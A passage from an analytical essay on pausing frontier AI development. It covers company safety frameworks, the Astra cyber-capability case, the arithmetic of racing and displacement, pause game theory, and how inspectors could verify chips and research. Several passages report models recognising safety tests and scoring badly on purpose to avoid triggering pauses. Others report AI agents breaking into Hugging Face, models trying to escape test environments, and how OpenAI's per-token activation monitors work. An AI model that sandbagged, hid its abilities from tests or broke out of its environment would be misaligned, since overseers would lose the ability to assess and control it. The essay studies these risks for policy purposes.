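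4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participating developers could not release the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop doing the related research as well as publishing it. If the research continued, better methods would accumulate during the pause.

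Alaga and Schuett leave open when a model fails and which other models count as similar, and how much the scheme would stop depends on both definitions. They want a high threshold for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but a threshold set too high would miss dangerous models. If "similar" meant trained with about as much compute, one failure could stop every frontier model in the world.

They compare four versions, which differ in why a developer would stop.

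| Version | Why developers pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure or never run the tests |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | Competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | They have agreed to stop if any model fails the auditor's tests | Developers can decline to sign up or later withdraw |
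| Law | They must test, and must pause if they find dangerous capabilities | It binds only developers within reach of the legislature |

Alaga and Schuett stress antitrust law more than any other obstacle, and they think a third party that passes on the warning could reduce this obstacle. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the survey did not settle which capabilities are dangerous enough.

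### What companies promised

Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels with safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outruns the safety procedures. In October 2024 the company made the policy more flexible but repeated in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

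Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's main reason, as GovAI summarises it, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed alone would only fall behind. The new version replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

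Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so its reason in 2026 would have been just as good then. The pledge made more sense if Anthropic expected other companies to copy it or governments to make it law. Karnofsky had already warned that if-then commitments might be too hard to enforce "across the board", which would leave only responsible developers keeping them.

He defends the change in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Critics reply that its staff routinely described the policy as binding, so dropping the pledge broke a promise even if the text allowed it. Anthropic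 has since issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the last of them on 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it means outsiders can rely on any promise only until the next version.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, kept the company's thresholds. But OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. If several companies had such a clause, the least careful of them could set the standard for all. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It objects that OpenAI doesn't say how certain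 it must be that the safeguards work, so the document isn't "much of a commitment".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with 65 criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under the paper's ideal policy, a company that cannot achieve the required safeguards pauses until it can. Most of the twelve instead use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Across all the criteria, of which pausing is a small part, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, before it dropped its pledge, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The study assessed only written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

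### The Astra case

OpenAI's policy had its hardest test in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

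OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, since a company that waits might be running a dangerous model in the meantime.

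It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI had already begun to restrict its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the finding of 7 August as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The finding itself led to monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and to the strictest security for all work on the model. Much of that work stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to safer systems.

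Under the new monitoring, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and four days later declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. Restarting before the declaration was consistent with the framework, which allows work on a Critical model to resume once the company has the safeguards, even if the model is no less capable.

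OpenAI judged that it had the required safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve, though OpenAI also uses further filters. At launch, OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities, then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

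The commitment did slow OpenAI down, at considerable cost, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework while the case was still open, although the changes it described were stricter. OpenAI's rivals were not obliged to respond, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a finding that Astra had failed would have stopped work on similar models everywhere.

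### How triggers fail

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, its top cyber threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had therefore not officially crossed that threshold, although the break-in did more than any other incident to slow the company. A threshold covers only the dangers that the company thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown ones.

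The wording is also hard to apply. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems without saying how many, so two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer, and the argument could last much longer for a less obvious capability.

Models that recognise tests can distort the decisions to start and end a pause. A model could hide an ability so that it never triggers a pause, and 80,000 Hours notes that researchers have caught models deliberately scoring badly after working out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. Astra is unlikely to have done this, given its perfect score on one hacking benchmark. The evidence that ended the pause is a bigger worry. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time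 and Astra never did, but Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model behaves well in $n$ tests but recognises a share $r$ of them, and its behaviour in those tells us nothing. The highest rate of bad behaviour still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/((1-r)n)}.$$

If a model passes 100 safety tests and recognises none of them as tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. If it recognises half of them, and those results are discarded, the bound rises to 6%, which is still useful. If it recognises 95%, the bound is 45%, and the tests are nearly worthless. A model that recognises half of all safety tests could recognise a much higher share of those that present an obvious temptation to misbehave, since these may be the easiest to spot.

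A threshold can also trigger a pause too late, because the company already has the dangerous model when the model fails the test. Alaga and Schuett's fourth step addresses this by isolating the model immediately, but OpenAI was still moving work on Astra to safer systems eleven days after its warning. A lower threshold would leave time to prepare, but it would also cause more pauses that prove unnecessary.

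### Outside evaluators and legal force

OpenAI's own fix is to rely less on a single capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), every model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. But the reviews are internal, and the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them is part of the same organisation.

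The shared thresholds Pachocki proposed, described in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), would remove the excuse in OpenAI's 2025 clause, because rivals would have to meet the same requirements. It would still matter who interprets such standards, because doing so will require judgement, as Altman and Brockman concede in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

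Embedded evaluators, the outside teams that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit, can see how a model behaves in training and in everyday use by staff, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Alaga and Schuett suggested similar powers for a third party, including the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. If one organisation had teams inside several companies, its contracts could let it warn all of them when one model failed an evaluation. It would then be the shared auditor in the third version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

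The evaluators have no power to stop anything, and a company that gave them access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it. thezvi supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He expects that a company acting in bad faith could write one that passes.

Amodei therefore wants a law, arguing that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The mandatory tests and blocking powers he outlines would make the pledge his own company abandoned in February a legal duty for every frontier developer in the country.

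California already gives company promises some legal force. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is tiny for companies of this size. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a company cannot easily violate a policy that says it "may consider" pausing. thezvi points out that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a compliance framework in May, and described some practices under its Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires. Courts may therefore be unable to enforce the companies' strictest promises.

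Even a regulator with the power to block a model would have to rely on existing tests. In August, OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra's abilities as a reason to slow down, but in September it did not treat its testers' uncertainty about the model's safety as a reason to wait. A law could specify in advance whether such uncertainty is grounds for delay.

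## One company or one country slowing alone

Until a law binds every frontier developer, a company that pauses may do so alone, and a rival that keeps going may take the lead, which people in the field call displacement. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that stops alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Whether they are right depends on how far ahead the company is and how much more dangerous its rival would be.

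### The displacement argument as a sum

Suppose the danger comes from the first system to reach some level of capability. Developer $i$ gets there first with probability $p_i$, and its system then causes a catastrophe with probability $r_i$. The total risk is

$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i.$$

A developer that slows down and uses the time well lowers its own $r$. It also lowers its own $p$ and raises everybody else's.

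Suppose, purely for illustration, that developer A is three months ahead of developer B. A's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and B's would have a 20% chance because B is less careful. If A is certain to arrive first, the total risk is 10%. If A delays by six weeks and cuts its risk to 8%, it is still six weeks ahead, so the total risk falls to 8%. If A delays by five months, B arrives two months earlier than A, and the total risk rises to 20%, however safe A's system has become.

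Real leads are less certain than this. If the gap between the two has a standard deviation of two months, B overtakes A about 7% of the time when A doesn't delay and 23% of the time when A delays six weeks. The total risk is 10.7% in both cases, because the extra chance that B wins cancels the safety benefit of A's delay.

In the example so far, B has continued at full speed. The table shows the results when B's speed varies, assuming that A's risk falls by a fifth for every six weeks of delay and that B's stays at 20% even if B slows down.

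| How much B slows | A delays six weeks, lead certain | A delays six weeks, lead uncertain | A delays five months, lead certain | A delays five months, lead uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 10.7% | 20% | 17.6% |
| Half as much as A | 8% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| As much as A | 8% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 5.8% |

B's response matters much more for the long delay than for the short one. When the lead is uncertain, a five-month delay is a bad mistake if B ignores it, but it cuts the risk almost in half if B delays by the same amount.

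The calculation leaves out the danger from whoever comes second. If each system could cause a disaster whichever arrives first, the total risk is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$ without a delay. A five-month delay lowers it to about 24%, and being overtaken adds no risk. The displacement argument therefore holds only if the first system settles the outcome, or at least protects people from the second. Amodei believes something like this, since he expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

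The argument also depends on B being the more dangerous developer. Any company can present itself as A, and if two rivals each think the other is careless, both can use the same calculation to justify hurrying.

### Leaders also set the pace

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 essay for Time that AI is not really an arms race. In an arms race one side can win by getting ahead, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case everyone loses by hurrying. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one of them thinks his neighbour might be about to sprint, and that he would sprint more carefully himself. Whether to run depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second, and how the others react.

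Her last point matters most for the sum, because B is moving fast partly in response to A. When Anthropic began to compete seriously with OpenAI in 2023, critics said that without this competition OpenAI could have waited longer before each new release. If they are right, a leader that slows down also relieves some of the pressure on its rivals, and the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the top one.

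Anthropic's own theory also relies on the leader's influence, but more over norms than over speed. Amodei calls it the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that some responsible practice is possible and publishes its methods, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the displacement argument applied to countries.

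If A's six-week delay set an example that persuaded B to cut its risk from 20% to 15%, the total risk with an uncertain lead would be 9.6% instead of 10.7%. If B kept its speed, the five-month delay would lower the total risk only if B's risk fell below about 12%.

Amodei admits that the "race to the top" strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is bad on balance for anyone who thinks Anthropic's own standards are too low. He adds that a company can pursue the strategy from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that it still works there, but less powerfully.

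Companies have a mixed record so far of matching each other's safety promises. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators within days, but doing so slowed it little. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause could have set it back a great deal, and too few other companies made the same promise for Anthropic to keep it. In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

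### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was delaying the release of Mythos. He said the company first had models of this class in February but made them generally available only in June, once stronger cyber safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

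That was a lead in products, since Anthropic could still use Mythos internally. Rivals did not catch up immediately. Meta released Muse Spark the day after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos, but Artificial Analysis, which compares models, ranked it fourth, one point behind the older model Anthropic was already selling. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that a shortage of chips also influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. Days earlier, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from running its models through some outside agent tools. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone anyway, it gave up less by restricting the model than Amodei implies.

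In theory, delays like this should be costly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says that companies earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors match it. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the second quarter, most of which fell within the Mythos delay, than in the third, after the release (145% against 45%). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames the weaker quarter on models that customers disliked and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos in March, so these figures show only that the delay did not cripple the company.

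OpenAI's September pause was much shorter. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by about 6% in 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, and a month later thezvi considered it clearly the best model on sale. But Anthropic had trained it before the pause, so the pause cannot explain its success. OpenAI says the pause did hurt its competitive position but has published no figure for the effect.

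The same problem of timing affects the evidence on Anthropic's six-week delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last, Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Google was plainly not slowing down to match Anthropic, but it must have begun training those models long before Anthropic's delay. The delay will affect the model that Anthropic starts in January, so if Anthropic loses its place as a result, that will show only when that model comes out.

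Anthropic's hold on general releases could hurt the company sooner, because customers who want the newest models can buy Google's or OpenAI's. Lotz reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of A's lead in the example, and leads in this market seem at least as uncertain as A's, since no company has kept first place for long.

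Share prices are little help in estimating the cost. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 19 November. They fell to $73.85 by 25 November, then rose about 11% on the 30th, the day of Amodei's essay, to reach $102.34, according to InfoCom. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay for five weeks from Anthropic's prospectus.

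### Whether outsiders can check

The newsletter Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day wait before a new model helps improve its successors has the same weakness, because Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check which jobs used the model.

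Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, is the best evidence that the company postponed work. In it, Anthropic says it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches distrusts the company's motives but accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that delays could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

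A legal document can show that a company moved a date, but not that the company lost anything by moving it. Amodei admits in a note to his essay that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could examine computing logs to determine how much, but they may find it hard to follow up on what they learn. After METR and the safety group Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

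Like the public, a company can't tell whether a competitor that announces a pause has really slowed. It therefore has little reason to slow down in response, which makes the case in the top row of the table more likely.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company would not go much further alone. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by getting AI to improve AI. Five weeks later, it adopted a 14-day wait that slightly slows that loop.

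### How far the United States leads China

The same calculation applies to a whole country, but the leads are longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch AI counts from public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

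The difference in computing power suggests a longer lead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk suspects that they gain more than this by following closely, because they can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and tasks for much less. It calls the whole effect drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

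Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimated that America had ten times China's compute, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. It compared the two countries' total computing power, not just what the leading companies can use, so the later figure of 16 doesn't show that the gap has grown. It argued that safety rules would set America back too little to decide the race, but a pause would set it back further.

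### What a national slowdown would spend

Chinese companies would catch up in seven to nine months if every American developer stopped and they kept their present speed. But part of that speed comes from copying American models, and they would have no new ones to copy. They would be 13 to 14 months behind if they relied only on their own resources, so catching up could take more than a year. The actual time is probably between these two estimates, because the methods they have already copied would remain useful.

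Restricting compute would shrink the lead less than many people expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would cut their underlying lead from 13 months to just under 10. After drafting, their practical lead would be three to five months, compared with six and a half now. If they gave up three quarters of their compute, the practical lead would be between zero and three months. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, each doubling gives roughly four to seven months, so halving compute could use up most of the lead.

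Amodei's proposed waiting period would shrink the lead gradually. Suppose again that a new model doubles the pace of research, so a 90-day wait extends the work on its successor from 90 days to 135. Repeating the wait for every generation would make progress a third slower, a loss of four months a year. If China kept its present speed, a seven-month lead would last about 21 months. If Chinese companies slowed half as much because they had less to copy, it would last three and a half years, long enough for a government to review the rule several times.

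Holding back finished models from release may not shrink the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each model private for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material, and the true gap might even widen. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos is one rough test. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after its general release. That is about the usual gap, so the delay doesn't seem to have widened the lead much or shrunk it.

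Distilling leading models may also become harder. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. If the cut lasts, a US slowdown would give up less ground to Chinese companies, because they would depend more on their own compute.

How much the United States would lose if China overtook it depends on the kind of danger. The risk of an accident with a misaligned system depends on how careful its developer is, and the haste with which Chinese companies release models is weak evidence that they are less careful. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is about who would hold the power, so it would remain even if their AI worked exactly as intended. Someone who shares that worry will assign China a much higher $r$ than someone who thinks only about accidents.

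The average American lead across skills may also be misleading. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where they have copied the most and where customers can see a model's actions even if its reasoning is hidden. AI research is mostly software work, so the American lead is probably shortest in the skill that would matter most for recursive self-improvement.

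## Whether a mutual slowdown would hold

A country that slows alone uses up its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower keeps racing, a domestic rule like Amodei's waiting period makes the leader's development safer but raises the risk to the world, because the follower can catch up just when models are most dangerous. If both countries pause, neither loses ground and both face less risk. But each might gain more by continuing development in secret, so a joint pause lasts only if neither country wants to cheat or neither could get away with it.

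### When each side would rather race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose to pause or race, and each country's outcome is scored out of 100. If both pause, each gets 50. If one races alone without a catastrophe, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race without a catastrophe, each gets 50. A catastrophe leaves both with 0, and its probability is $r_1$ if one country races and $r_2$ if both do. These scores are invented, but the reasoning holds for a wide range of them.

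If both governments put $r_1$ at 10% and $r_2$ at 20%, their expected scores are as follows, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 40 each when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The scores change if the governments think AI is much more dangerous and put $r_1$ at 50% and $r_2$ at 60%.

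| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, and to race only if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether each side trusts the other to pause.

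The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when a country expects less from racing alone than from a joint pause. If a lone winner gets $W$, that happens when

$$r_1 > 1-\frac{50}{W}.$$

With $W$ at 80, the threshold is 37.5%. If the winner would get only 55, perhaps because rivals could soon copy its AI, the threshold falls to 9%. So governments can come to prefer restraint because they fear AI more or because they expect less from winning.

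Fear slightly above the threshold is not enough. At 50% and 60%, A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, but at 40% and 50%, it should pause only if it is at least 87% sure that B will. Both governments also have to be afraid. If B's leaders put $r_1$ at 10%, they will race, and A will race in response unless it thinks a second racer would make disaster very likely (above 80% when A puts $r_1$ at 50%).

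Companies face the same problem. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that slowing down would make AI safer. A company that would slow down once its rivals did is in a stag hunt, while one that would use their restraint to pull ahead is in a prisoner's dilemma. While all the companies are racing, outsiders can't tell which kind each one is.

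Inspection can make a prisoner's dilemma behave like a stag hunt. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability $d$, early enough for the other country to start racing again. In the first table, cheating brings $72-32d$ on average, which is less than the 50 from keeping to the slowdown if $d$ is above 69%. If the governments put the risks at 30% and 40%, inspectors need to catch only 23% of cheats, because a government that fears the risks more gains less by cheating.

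Proponents of the hardwired pause, which would stop the production of training chips, also argue that countries deal with each other repeatedly, so the immediate gain from cheating may be smaller than the loss when the agreement collapses. This argument fails if a secret lead would settle the contest permanently, because other countries would have no later chance to punish the cheating.

### More racers and better-informed racers

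The tables allow only two choices, but a developer that races can also choose how much care to take. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model $n$ teams, each with a capability $c$ drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Teams also have a degree of enmity $e$. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and at $e=1$ it considers that as bad as a disaster.

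How much safety the teams keep depends on what they know.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses $s=\mu/(ne)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s=c/(1+(n-1)e)$.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses $s=\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. With any more safety than that, it would be worth the second team's while to overtake it by taking less care.

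In each case $s$ cannot exceed 1. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win by skill and more tempted to skimp on safety. The race is also more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without skimping, and a leader that sees a close rival has to skimp to stay ahead. Reducing enmity between teams makes the race much safer. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make even a continuing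 race safer by reducing enmity.

Adding a team does not always raise the risk. When $\mu=1$, teams know their own capability and enmity is below about one seventh, a third team slightly lowers the risk, because the best of three teams is probably stronger than the best of two and can take more care. But governments that distrust each other enough to need inspectors are unlikely to have enmity that low.

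Inspection can help a pause hold despite the result about knowledge, because inspectors make a promise to pause believable. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and they use what they know only to judge how much safety they can give up. The result does suggest that inspectors should tell each side whether the other is keeping the rules and as little as possible about how good its models are.

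### What inspectors can check

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a pause would fail because nobody can verify frontier capability. But an agreement doesn't have to measure capability if inspectors can check what developers need to increase it, such as chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides that work into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

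New chips are the easiest to track. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. If tracking failed, governments could shut down the few factories involved. A new factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to hide today.

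In a known data centre, inspectors can watch the machines, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also proposes building limits into the hardware, such as a cap on operations or a chip that stops working without a current licence. If governments trust none of this, they can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett points out that they would then lose the income from inference as well, so restraint would cost far more. Better monitoring would therefore help mainly by making a pause more affordable.

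Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the total, though it was meant to include only very large ones.

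Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft treaty would limit a training run to $10^{24}$ operations. Ten thousand H100s could complete that many in about three days at 40% of their top speed, or about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second each. Satellites are not nearly enough to enforce a limit that low, so inspectors would depend on sales records, electricity use and informants.

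Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two jobs do. As methods improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, and a small room full of chips is hard to tell from any other room. But if inspectors could track all new chips, they would need only one thorough search, when the agreement began.

### Why research is hardest to check

Research leaves much less evidence for inspectors to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and researchers developed about half of the improvements in Barnett's list with less computing power than one such cluster. The same people and machines can also do permitted work, such as safety research or running existing models, so inspectors would need to understand an experiment to know whether it broke the rules.

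Scher considers three kinds of violator. A secret state project is the most dangerous and has the best security. Established companies have the most expertise, but inspectors know where they are. Academics and small groups working illegally would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as a US financial regulator does with 10 to 30% of the fines it collects, and offer their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers or search premises at short notice. Companies that declare themselves could have auditors permanently on site, and AI systems could read all their code and report only suspected violations. But someone would have to ensure that the AI reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked or corrupted it. Some of the 28 methods are not ready for use,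 and Scher thinks others may prove undesirable.

Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to keep track of them. AI systems that do research would remove this advantage, because anyone with the weights can copy them and small ones may run on ordinary computers. But inspectors can monitor an AI system constantly without violating anyone's privacy.

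AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler approach for known companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each frontier company, with broad physical access and the right to read staff messages and work logs. This needs no new technology. Inspectors would probably catch a large forbidden project at a known company, because many employees would have to keep it secret, but they would not catch a secret project elsewhere. Inspections would also reveal to each government much of what the other's companies know, and Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold some secrets even from evaluators they invited in.

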